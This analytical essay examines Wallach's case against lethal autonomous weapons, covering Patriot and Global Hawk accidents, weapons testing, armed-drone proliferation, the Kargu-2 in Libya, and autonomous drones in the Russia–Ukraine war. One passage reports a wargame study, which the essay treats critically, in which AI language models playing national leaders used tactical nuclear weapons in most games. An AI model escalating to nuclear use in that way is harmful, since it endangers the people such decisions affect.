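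Hawley draws on both theories. He calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, but he also criticises the Army for moving operators to other jobs before they had mastered the Patriot. The two views are compatible if good habits make accidents rarer without eliminating them. Ding thinks Perrow's theory fits the false missile tracks fairly well, because designers would have struggled to foresee them, but fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because the Army already knew about many of the problems involved.

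High reliability may be hard to achieve in war. Many of the organisations in these studies could put safety first, but a Patriot crew that waits for more information may die if the threat is real. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. But an American general described the operators' job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that people can supervise an automatic weapon well for long.

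Even if the theory is right, it also gives little reassurance about proliferation. A country can export a weapon with its software and manuals, but the buyer has to develop its own experienced crews and its own habit of reporting mistakes.

### Wallach's runway accident and his 2016 testimony

Wallach's own example, in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, is a much smaller accident. On 6 December 1999 a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, landed safely in California and stopped. It then sped up, veered off the runway and collapsed its nose gear, causing $5.3 million in damage. Wallach treats this as a failure of coordination, in which operators did the wrong thing because they misunderstood what a partly intelligent machine was doing. Engineers often respond to such failures by giving the machine more autonomy, but he argues that this can make its actions even harder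 to anticipate.

The Air Force's findings only partly support him. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reported that the drone had received a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots (about 178 miles per hour). Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, reported that investigators blamed a software glitch. Better coordination might have caught the error, but a simple speed limit in the software might have worked too.

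In testimony to the UN talks in April 2016, published as *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) told delegates that autonomous weapons are best understood as complex adaptive systems. He meant systems that respond to their surroundings and occasionally act in ways nobody can foresee from their parts. A small change can push such a system past a tipping point, after which it behaves quite differently.

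He argued that only exhaustive testing could rule out surprises, and that such testing was very costly or impossible. If a weapon's behaviour depended on just 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether a radio link works, there would be 1,048,576 combinations to test. At one a minute, testing them all would take about two years, and engineers might have to start again if they changed the software.

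In practice, testers sample the combinations that seem most important, and even this takes time. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, the Army began testing one Patriot upgrade in May 2012 and finished in January 2013, after a second round of checks for faults that software changes might have introduced. Wallach thought that no military could afford to keep doing this for constantly upgraded weapons, and weapons that learn in the field would be even harder to test.

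Wallach also told delegates to judge a weapon's risk by multiplying the probability of a bad event by its consequences. Suppose two weapons each have a one in 10,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. If one would kill ten people and the other 100,000, the expected deaths are 0.001 and 10. He therefore wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that could launch nuclear warheads, even if they rarely failed.

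The formula requires a probability, but Wallach's main point is that nobody can calculate a reliable one for a truly unforeseen event. The formula still supports his advice about nuclear weapons, because when the possible harm is enormous, even a small error in the probability matters a great deal.

### When two untested systems meet

Another Global Hawk accident shows that separate systems can interfere with each other even within one country. In March 1999, a drone flying from Edwards Air Force Base picked up a signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada that ordered it to end its flight, and the $45 million aircraft crashed. FlightGlobal reported that the bases were in separate training areas and did not have to coordinate their radio frequencies.

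The Air Force could fix this by having the two bases communicate. Enemies have good reason not to share such information with each other, because revealing how a weapon chooses targets makes it easier to deceive. Tests against captured equipment can help, but the enemy may install new software the day before a battle.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how tests could mislead both sides. Suppose that two countries program their drones to answer an attack with 90% of the force they detect. When each country tests its own drones against one another, clashes die down, and after thirty responses the force is about 4% of what it was. But suppose that each side's sensors also overestimate unfamiliar enemy weapons by 20%, an error that neither country could discover by testing its own drones against one another. Each response is then 1.08 times as strong as the attack before it, and after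 thirty responses the fighting is about ten times as intense.

Governments might reduce the danger without sharing code, for example by agreeing that drones near a border will never return fire without a human order. But each side would have to trust that the other's software followed the agreement.

Wargames offer some evidence about how such encounters might go. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a game at RAND, an American research institute, about a future crisis involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas. Players changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve, and the speed of the weapons then led to unintended escalation. This makes Wallach's worry more plausible, but a single game cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

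Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. The result is alarming, but it concerns strategic decisions, not target selection by drones. Leaders in a game also do not face the consequences of their choices, and the rules may have made nuclear weapons seem more usable than they are.

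### Better tests and mathematical proofs

Testing has improved since Wallach spoke. In 2022 and 2023, American engineers tested AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter with human safety pilots on board. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This is fairly good evidence against the claim that no military can keep retesting software as it changes, although the tests involved a single experimental aircraft and a highly skilled team.

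Ding's other hopeful example is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force planned flights with software that its own programmers had developed in close contact with users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the software, the programmers made several fixes within 12 hours. The case shows that a military can find and repair faults quickly under pressure, although planning software does not have to identify an enemy.

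Formal verification goes further than testing. Engineers write down a rule for a program and prove mathematically that the program will obey it for every input the rule covers. This used to require years of expert work, but AI has made it much easier. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny and 27% of those in Lean, two languages used for such proofs. On a related task in Dafny, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

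In 2017 Wallach thought existing methods were inadequate for weapons that learn or plan, but he accepted that better ones might appear. The Patriot shows what such methods could and could not do. The Tornado matched the computer's description of a missile, so a proof that the software followed its instructions would not have saved the crew. But engineers could also have proved that changing a launcher from standby to ready would never fire a missile without a separate command, which would have saved White if Hawley's account is correct.

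Proofs therefore work best for limits that people can state precisely, such as a maximum range or a time when the weapon must switch itself off. It is much harder to prove that a weapon will not attack a friendly aircraft, because the software has to infer which aircraft are friendly from imperfect sensor data.

Not all the institutions that check weapons have grown stronger as testing methods have improved. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff by about half. Good methods will not help much if too few people have the time and authority to use them.

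### What others would need

A poorer state that wanted to match American testing would need test ranges, realistic targets, skilled crews and evaluators who could delay a weapon that its generals wanted. Few countries could stage a trial like the one in October 2012, when the United States tested the Patriot together with Aegis and a third missile-defence system at remote sites in the Pacific.

A state could save money by buying a weapon its maker had already tested, but it would still need to run its own tests. The Patriot shot down a Tornado because its criteria for identifying enemy missiles, which were meant to work anywhere, were too broad for Kuwait. A buyer with different aircraft, radio codes and neighbours would face different errors.

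Simple weapons are easier to check. An armed group could fly a short-range drone over empty land and learn whether it reliably stops at a set boundary. The group could also use free proof software, so some safety tools may spread along with the weapons. Testing whether the drone can tell soldiers from civilians in a crowded town would be much harder, and a group that does not mind killing civilians has little reason to try.

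## How armed drones spread from a few states to many

Armed drones are the closest precedent for Wallach's claim that robotic weapons spread beyond the militaries that first build them. The United States carried out its first drone strike in Afghanistan in November 2001. Twenty-five years later, more than fifty states own armed drones. Their history can show how quickly a new weapon spreads between states and how well new owners use it. It is weaker evidence about weapons that choose their own targets, because a crew on the ground normally flies these drones and decides when to fire.

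### From three owners to 54

The fullest public list is *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) by Drone Wars UK, a British group that campaigns against these weapons. MALE stands for "medium altitude, long endurance" and describes reusable aircraft, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, that can circle for many hours. The list leaves out smaller drones that destroy themselves when they attack.

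Israel and Britain were the next to use armed drones. Palestinians began reporting Israeli drone strikes in 2004, though Israeli officials did not admit to them until July 2022. Britain bought Reapers from the United States and first attacked with one in May 2008. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) found that no other country had armed drones before 2011, but 18 more obtained them by 2019.

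| Date | States with armed drones |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 |
| 2019 | 21 |
| March 2025 | 48 |
| November 2026 | 54 |

The last two figures are from Drone Wars UK, which published the earlier one in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). By these figures, ownership has doubled about every four years since 2010, though growth has slowed in the past two years.

The counts are roughly comparable at best, because researchers disagree about which states qualify. The same three scholars counted 18 owners instead of 21 in another study with data up to 2019, *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* The latest list of 54 states includes Jordan, which has reportedly withdrawn its Chinese drones from service, and Turkmenistan, which may have bought its drones for prestige. It also includes Somalia, although Turkey told UN investigators in 2023 that the drones there were its own.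 Even if a dozen of the 54 were mistakes, the total would still be 14 times the 2010 figure.

### Missile rules and new sellers

Most of the new owners bought their drones, at first usually from China. According to Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), nine of the eleven states that gained armed drones between 2013 and 2018 got them from China. Over the next three years, six of eleven new owners got them from Turkey and only three from China. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, records 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of those sales, China 26% and the United States 8%.

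Israel and Iran also supply armed drones. Germany ordered the Israeli Heron TP after a long public debate, and Iranian drones have reached Ethiopia, Sudan and Russia. Iran also arms allied groups with drones.

The ranking of suppliers depends on what people count. Small Wars Journal counts individual drones in Africa and puts China first with 587 of 1,959, ahead of Israel with 325 and Turkey with 291. The United States supplied 247, but only 29 of them after 2020.

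American companies made the best-known armed drones, yet the United States exported them to just one country between 2011 and 2019, according to Horowitz and colleagues. One reason was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary agreement that the G7 countries reached in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest rules apply to any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members agree to export these only rarely. The Reaper therefore falls under much the same rules as a cruise missile, although it is designed to return after each mission.

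China and Iran never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Turkey joined in 1997, but its TB2 drone carries only about 150 kilograms, too little for the regime's strictest rules to apply. Turkey's newer Akinci can carry more than a tonne, yet Turkey has delivered it to at least six countries. The MTCR cannot stop such sales because each member makes its own export decisions.

CNAS argues that American adherence to the agreement encouraged Chinese and Turkish competition and reduced Washington's influence over who acquired drones. In July 2020 the first Trump administration loosened its reading of the rules by moving drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour into a less strict category, but CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones. In September 2025 the State Department went further by deciding to review sales of large drones like those of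 crewed military aircraft.

A single supplier's refusal to sell armed drones may achieve little. The United Arab Emirates already had Chinese armed drones when the US State Department approved a sale of Reapers in July 2020. The Biden administration then paused the sale. By September 2022 Turkey had reportedly delivered 20 TB2 drones to the Emirates, and Akincis followed.

This is good evidence for Wallach's point that one state's restraint does not bind the others. But the years before 2011 suggest that controlling supply can work for a while. Almost a decade after the first American strike, only three states had armed drones, and the number rose quickly when China began to sell them. Other countries may have wanted drones less in those years, or lacked the satellites needed to fly them far. Even so, a small group of cautious sellers probably delayed the spread until a less cautious seller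 could offer a good enough drone.

### Who buys armed drones, and why

Statistical studies suggest that states did not buy drones simply because the United States had them, so the spread of drones is not clear support for the premise that others imitate a leading military.

In *Droning On* (2017), Fuhrmann and Horowitz assembled the first systematic data on which countries acquired drones. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek them. Both democracies and autocracies were more likely to develop armed drones than governments that mixed features of the two. A country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it succeeded in acquiring the most sophisticated drones.

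In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) studied countries from 1994 to 2019. They found that until 2010 a country's type of government made no significant difference to whether it pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both. They attribute this change to China's arrival as an exporter, which made drones easier to get for governments that the United States would not supply. They also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, whatever threats they faced.

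Governments that want drones for status are imitating others, since a weapon brings prestige only if admired militaries have it. But a government fighting an insurgency has its own reason to buy drones, and would probably want them even if the United States had never flown one. It may also be right to want them, because Schwartz and colleagues compared countries before and after they obtained armed drones and found that drone programmes were associated with significant reductions in terrorism. Drones may not account for the whole reduction, since a government that buys them may also be stepping up its other operations.

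When rivalry seems to drive drone purchases, the rival is often a neighbour. Serbia planned to buy TB2s but angrily cancelled after Turkey delivered some to Kosovo, and it later turned to Israel. The Democratic Republic of the Congo received Chinese drones in 2023, and a satellite image published in early 2024 showed a TB2 in Rwanda, which backs rebels in the Congo. These cases fit the premise that rivals push each other forward, but American restraint would have done little to stop them.

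### Owning a drone and using it well

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that most people were worrying too much about the spread of drones. They studied surveillance drones, loitering munitions and uncrewed combat aircraft. They reasoned that a country needs laboratories, test sites and long experience to build an advanced weapon, and the right organisation and infrastructure to use it. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to meet these requirements.

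The Gillis wrote in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (The Diplomat, 2016) that a single high-end drone such as the Reaper needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. A military satellite programme costs billions of dollars, and without satellites most countries could not fly a drone much more than 100 kilometres from its base. Even the United States, which had the most experience, blamed human error for 40% of its drone crashes. The Gillis concluded that drone strikes "will not proliferate".

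That prediction was wrong. About twenty of the states on the Drone Wars UK list have reportedly carried out strikes, several of them across a border. A strike by Djibouti, for example, reportedly injured three civilians inside Ethiopia in January 2026.

The Gillis also misjudged Turkey. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown*, published in The Diplomat in May 2016, they pointed out that Turkey had not managed to build its own version of the Predator, then a 20-year-old design, and was trying to buy Reapers from the United States. But the Turkish army had received its first six TB2s that March, and by September it was using them against Kurdish fighters. Within five years Turkey was the world's largest supplier of military drones. If Washington had sold it the Reapers, Turkey might have had less reason to build an export industry.

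A count of drone owners does not refute the Gillis' more careful claim that only the richest and most advanced countries could use drones to change the global balance of power. The Gillis also warned that drones were vulnerable to air defences. Ukraine used TB2s heavily in the first months of the Russian invasion in 2022, but lost at least eight, and observers have seen few or none since that August. Looking back after ten years, Kreuzer, in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, found that long-range strategic drones had spread little, while smaller tactical drones had spread widely.

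Many buyers have also had trouble operating their drones, as the Gillis expected. Iraq's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers instead of Islamic State fighters. Iraq had bought at least four Chinese drones, but by 2019 crashes and poor maintenance had left it with only one that worked, according to an American military report. Niger received six TB2s in 2022 before it had finished the base for them or trained the pilots.

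The Gillis may have underestimated how much of this support a country can buy or borrow. In 2020, Azerbaijan used TB2s effectively against Armenian forces within months of ordering them, and Turkish contractors may have flown them. Qatar's pilots trained for four months, and the manufacturer promised two years of support. A state without a drone corps can rent one, at least for a while, but it may then be hard to tell whose rules and judgment govern each strike.

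New users of armed drones may not be careful with them. In December 2023 a Nigerian drone strike killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival. In April 2026 another killed at least 100, according to local and human rights organisations. These attacks fit Wallach's premise that other owners do not have to match a leading military's standards, though American and Israeli drones have also killed many civilians. The Nigerian strikes also illustrate that having a person approve each attack does little good if that person has poor information or is careless.

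### Libya and the Kargu-2

The best-known case in which drones may have attacked without such approval comes from the war in Libya. Early in 2020 Turkey was helping the UN-recognised Government of National Accord fight forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported on violations of the UN arms embargo by both sides' backers.

At first the government's TB2s did badly because Haftar's forces easily shot them down with Russian-made Pantsir air-defence systems. Turkey then sent warships, air-defence missiles, jamming equipment and experienced military advisers. The same drones became far more effective, and by June the government's forces had driven Haftar's away from Tripoli. This supports the Gillis' view that a drone needs a whole military system around it, but it also shows that a foreign patron can supply that system in a few months.

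The panel wrote that the government's side had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys with drones or with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small loitering munition with four rotors. The panel added that operators had programmed these weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

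Many news reports took this to mean that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time. But the panel described how operators had programmed the weapons, and did not say that any particular attack had happened without a radio link or which weapon had hit whom. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel did not state for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Some readers also misread a phrase about "significant casualties", which in context refers to the Pantsir systems, not to Haftar's soldiers.

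STM denied that the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said an operator had to press a button and could cancel the attack at any time before the strike, according to The EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* noted that the allegations came from people whose names were kept confidential, so outsiders could not question them.

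The company's advertising made its denial harder to accept, because STM had said that the drone used machine learning to respond to targets such as vehicles and people. But it had also said that the Kargu could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". A weapon that flies to coordinates a soldier has entered may not be autonomous, because a person has chosen the target.

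*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for law students, reproduces an article from The Verge in which experts disagreed about the evidence. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had. He noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the battle, so it was hard to attribute any death to a particular weapon.

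Kallenborn also explained that watching an attack would not show whether a person or the software chose the target, since a Kargu-2 looks the same either way. Wreckage can prove that the drone was there, but to learn how it chose its target, an investigator would probably need its settings, its flight log or a recording of its radio traffic. The people who have these are usually the ones under suspicion. Anyone trying to verify a treaty would face the same difficulty.

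Libya is therefore weak evidence that autonomous weapons have killed people, but better evidence that weapons capable of autonomy spread despite legal restrictions. The panel listed Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 as an embargo violation. It also listed a transfer of the radar-hunting Harpy, whose autonomy is not in doubt, but did not name the state responsible.

STM has since talked much more openly about autonomy. In May 2026 a single operator launched 20 Kargus in a live-fire exercise in front of visitors from 50 countries, and Güleryüz praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". According to STM (2026), the drones detected and classified targets themselves, and the company has exported the Kargu to 15 countries. But it also described the targets as "designated", and in a test earlier that year the swarm attacked "on a single command". Again, the public description does not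 make clear how much the operator decided.

### Rules for suppliers and buyers

A few years earlier, the Dutch peace organisation PAX had asked arms companies what limits they set on such weapons. In *Slippery Slope*, Slijper (2019) reported on 50 companies, chosen for their size or the relevance of their products. He rated four as "best practice" because they explained how they kept people in control. Sixteen were of "medium concern" and 30 of "high concern", including STM and Raytheon, the maker of the Patriot.

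PAX helped found the campaign for a ban, and its ratings partly measured companies' willingness to answer a questionnaire. It rated a company "high concern" if the company worked on relevant technology and did not reply meaningfully, even if it had strict rules it preferred not to discuss. The survey is seven years old, so it does not cover what these companies promise now.

The products in the survey may be more informative than the ratings. Twelve of the companies, from Australia, China, Israel, Poland, Russia, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States, made loitering munitions. The Gillis had listed these among the weapons that even rich countries struggled to produce or adopt. By 2019, a buyer who disliked one supplier's conditions could try many others.

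CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* describes early efforts by the United States, alone and with other governments, to respond to the spread of drones and shape how other countries used them. But any conditions on American sales would have applied to few buyers, because the United States made only five or six of the 69 armed drone sales since 2018 that CNAS recorded.

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017) warned the first Trump administration that gaps and inconsistencies in American policy were weakening the country's influence over how drones spread. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* found that no binding international agreement deals specifically with armed drones and that existing export controls cover only part of the problem.

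Buyers seem to have copied the original users' methods more readily than their rules. Drone Wars UK observes that several African governments use Turkish drones against insurgents, imitating Western counter-terrorism campaigns. Goxho (2026) similarly argues that fighting from a distance was once a Western advantage but has become a "shared grammar of violence", which its inventors never intended.

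Some buyers have imposed their own limits. The Dutch parliament voted in April 2022 to arm the country's Reapers but left the final decision to the cabinet, which took another year to approve arming them. The defence ministry first confirmed in August 2026 that the drones were flying with weapons. Burkina Faso received five TB2s in spring 2022. By that August, its army had admitted that air strikes in the south-east had killed up to 37 civilians, and survivors told Reuters that drones had carried out the attacks.

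## Russia and Ukraine: autonomous drones on both sides

Armed drones took about ten years to spread beyond their first three owners. Ideas should spread faster between two armies that fight every day and collect each other's wreckage. Premise 4 of Wallach's argument is that one military's step towards autonomy prompts its rival to take the next. If that is right, the pattern should be visible in the war that began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

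Drones cause about 95% of Russian losses along the front line, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a keen promoter of autonomous weapons who was Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026 (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*). Many of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot crashes into a target while watching video from an onboard camera. A Pentagon official expects Ukraine to build six to seven million of them in 2026.

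### How jamming leads to autonomy

The radio link to an FPV drone carries commands one way and video the other. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, usually from closer to the drone than the pilot is. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel, so if the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres from it, the noise arrives 2,500 times as strong as the commands. Links therefore tend to break in the last moments of an attack, close to whatever the jammer is protecting. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 11 seconds to cover the final 300 metres.

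The obvious remedy is to let software fly the drone during those seconds. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and a small onboard computer keeps the drone pointed at it until impact. This is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still chooses the vehicle. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation published that August, describes such guidance as the only use of machine vision that had reached a large scale by then.

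Jamming can also cut the link much earlier in the flight, and it can block satellite navigation. Engineers respond by loading pictures of the ground into the drone, which compares them with the images from its camera. The drone can then find its own way to an area, and the pilot only has to pick the target. If the link is gone, either the software picks the target or the flight is wasted.

This last step needs little extra hardware, but the software is harder to write. The computer can follow a marked truck just by matching each picture with the one before it, but to find a truck that nobody has marked, it must recognise trucks in general, including muddy ones under camouflage nets, and ignore tractors.

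BlackSeaNews' *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, on a new version of the Russian Geran attack drone. The drone recognises targets, locks on to them and can finish an attack after losing contact with its operator. It is unclear whether it can attack something that no operator has confirmed.

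Besides autonomy, both armies counter jamming with drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. Jammers cannot affect these drones, but the cable limits their range and can snag.

Autonomy has advantages besides resistance to jamming. Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that a drone that sends no video gives off no signal, so ordinary drone detectors may miss it. Autonomy could also protect drone operators. Fedorov said in a July 2025 interview that Russia had formed a unit, Rubicon, to hunt Ukrainian operators (NV, 2025). He wanted operators to be able to work from anywhere in the country first, with full autonomy to follow, though he thought that would take years.

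### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine may already have tried full autonomy by then. The magazine New Scientist first reported the story on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source, Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described a test two years earlier near the eastern towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

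Dev.ua reported that soldiers programmed ten small quadcopters before launch to fly three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front, which took about ten minutes. The drones then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. People had chosen the area and the moment, but the software selected whom and what to hit. Nobody could watch or intervene because the drones had no radio link.

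Pilots flew drones over the area afterwards and found that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". Even if a separate drone hit each target, seven drones remain unaccounted for.

*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the state-linked Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that such a system has killed soldiers. He did not see the test himself. According to Glavnoe.in.ua, a military unit ran it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will.

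The date of the test is also uncertain. "Two years ago" points to mid-2024, but Glavnoe reports that the test took place during counteroffensive operations, which would fit the summer of 2023 better. A later flight over an active front could also find dead soldiers without establishing what had killed them.

Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in autonomy. Small Wars Journal reported that he is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. But a manufacturer gains little by embarrassing the government that buys its drones, and he volunteered that the army never used the system more widely. His account is plausible, but the word of one person who was not present is weak evidence for a historic first. Some commentators have nevertheless begun to treat the deaths as established. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously.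 Time for New Rules*, describes them as fact and hedges only on whether they were the first.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is far more physical evidence for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published its investigation of the attack on 24 August.

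Ukrainian officials and specialists told the newspaper that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and trained its software to recognise certain kinds of object, reportedly including propane tanks. On the final approach, the software was supposed to find a tank and steer into it. Before reaching that stage, the drone failed to clear a nearby building and hit a wall.

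The investigators' evidence supports some parts of this account better than others:

- The Molniyas had cameras but no antennas, and about six of them flew together without transmitting anything. This is good evidence that nobody was steering.
- They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia identified the module from photographs. But a drone could use the same computer and camera simply to follow stored pictures of the ground to a fixed point.
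- The computer's contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts say they found code listing the kinds of target it would recognise and attack. Only this shows that the software chose targets.

The most important claim depends on code that one side in the war has examined. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the modules inside, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. It is also unclear whether the code came from that drone.

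Beskrestnov had published a picture of an antenna-less Molniya on 1 July, five days before the deaths, and called it a bad sign. He predicted that finding a target, navigating and striking would "soon" be fully autonomous, which suggests he thought the Russians had not quite achieved this. The Russian news site Lenta.ru reported his claim the same day in *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026), attributing it to him rather than presenting it as a Russian admission.

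Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the American think tank CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous system killing civilians. She described the chips as the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*. "Experimenting" seems about right, because sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) put a typical launch at no more than ten drones. Kyiv Post, however, wrote of mass deployment in early July.

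Whether the Molniya counts as an autonomous weapon is debatable. The UN expert group understood a target to be chosen by a person when the attackers identify a particular formation, and here they identified a particular petrol station. If the station was the target, the software chose only the point of impact, but if the target was the tank, the software chose it from a class of objects. The Bakhmut drones were given only an area to search, so they fit the definition much better, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

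The deaths are also weak evidence on whether software picks targets badly, because the drone failed at flying around a building. People had decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and a piloted drone might have killed the same three people, or more if it had reached the propane. But autonomy did remove the chance for someone to see people sheltering nearby and turn the drone away. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes the related legal point that once a drone has lost contact, only the instructions it received before launch can show what its operators intended, and these instructions specified a kind of object rather than a victim.

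### Looking for imitation in the dates

If the two armies were copying each other's autonomy, their steps should follow one another in some recognisable order.

| Date | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| About mid-2024 | Reported test near Bakhmut | |
| February 2025 | | Deploys the V2U, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
| July 2025 | Fedorov names full autonomy as an eventual goal | |
| May 2026 | | Begins testing autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukraine |
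| June 2026 | Bakhmut test becomes public; interceptors bring down AI-equipped Molniyas | |
| July 2026 | Fedorov discloses tests in Crimea of systems that choose targets | Molniya kills three people in Zaporizhzhia |

No public evidence connects Russia's deployment of the V2U to the Bakhmut test, although the two sides appear to be taking turns. Russia had deployed the V2U about 16 months before the first public report of the test. Russian commanders could have learned of the test earlier through spies or survivors, but the survivors would have seen ten quadcopters that looked like any others.

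It is more plausible that Russia's drones influenced Ukraine's than the reverse. Some Molniyas failed to explode and came down almost intact, with readable code inside, so Ukrainian engineers had a Russian design to study. Fedorov revealed Ukraine's own tests 25 days after the Zaporizhzhia attack. But he did not present them as a response, and he had wanted full autonomy for at least a year. The tests may well have started before the attack.

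Both sides do copy other things. Russia's Geran is a version of the Iranian Shahed, and by July 2025 Fedorov was talking to RBC-Ukraine about a Ukrainian equivalent. Russia has also spread autonomy among its own weapons. Beskrestnov believes that Russia used the V2U to train the neural network he later found in the Molniya. Ukrainian intelligence reported in August 2026 that a new Russian cruise missile contained the same Nvidia computer, but that alone does not establish how autonomous the missile is.

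Russia and Ukraine make millions of FPV drones a year, so a software change could spread quickly, but nearly all of these drones need a pilot. Changes in the rules would be better evidence than these production figures, because a government that dropped a requirement for human approval might explain why. Neither side appears to have announced such a change in response to the other's drones.

Officials' stated motives fit premise 4 better than the dates do. In the RBC-Ukraine interview, Fedorov argued against pausing for even a day or a week, because Ukraine risked falling behind in the technology race. A year later he went further, saying "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that had them would be protected, according to razomua.media. A minister who believes this will want autonomous weapons whether or not a jammer is in range, and will want them more if the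 enemy is ahead. However, Fedorov was also trying to win money and support for his programme, and talk of a race helps with that.

### Jamming and the enemy's autonomy as rival causes

Each army may instead want autonomy because its piloted drones keep failing. In that case, it would want autonomous drones even if the enemy had none.

Much of the evidence fits this. Ukraine's reported test came before any known Russian deployment of an autonomous drone. According to Novinky's *Rusové v Záporoží hromadně nasadili autonomní drony s AI*, Beskrestnov said AI let the Molniya complete attacks despite heavy jamming and reach targets far behind the front. Fedorov's reason in 2025 was the danger to drone operators from Rubicon, which did not need autonomous weapons to hunt them. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) also blames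 battlefield incentives, and fears that people will lose their role in targeting altogether.

But the enemy creates most of these incentives. Ukraine jams Russia's attack drones, which gives Russia a reason to build drones that need no link to an operator. Russia hunts Ukraine's drone operators because they are effective, so Ukraine has a reason to automate their work. Each side is responding to the other's countermeasures, not imitating its autonomy.

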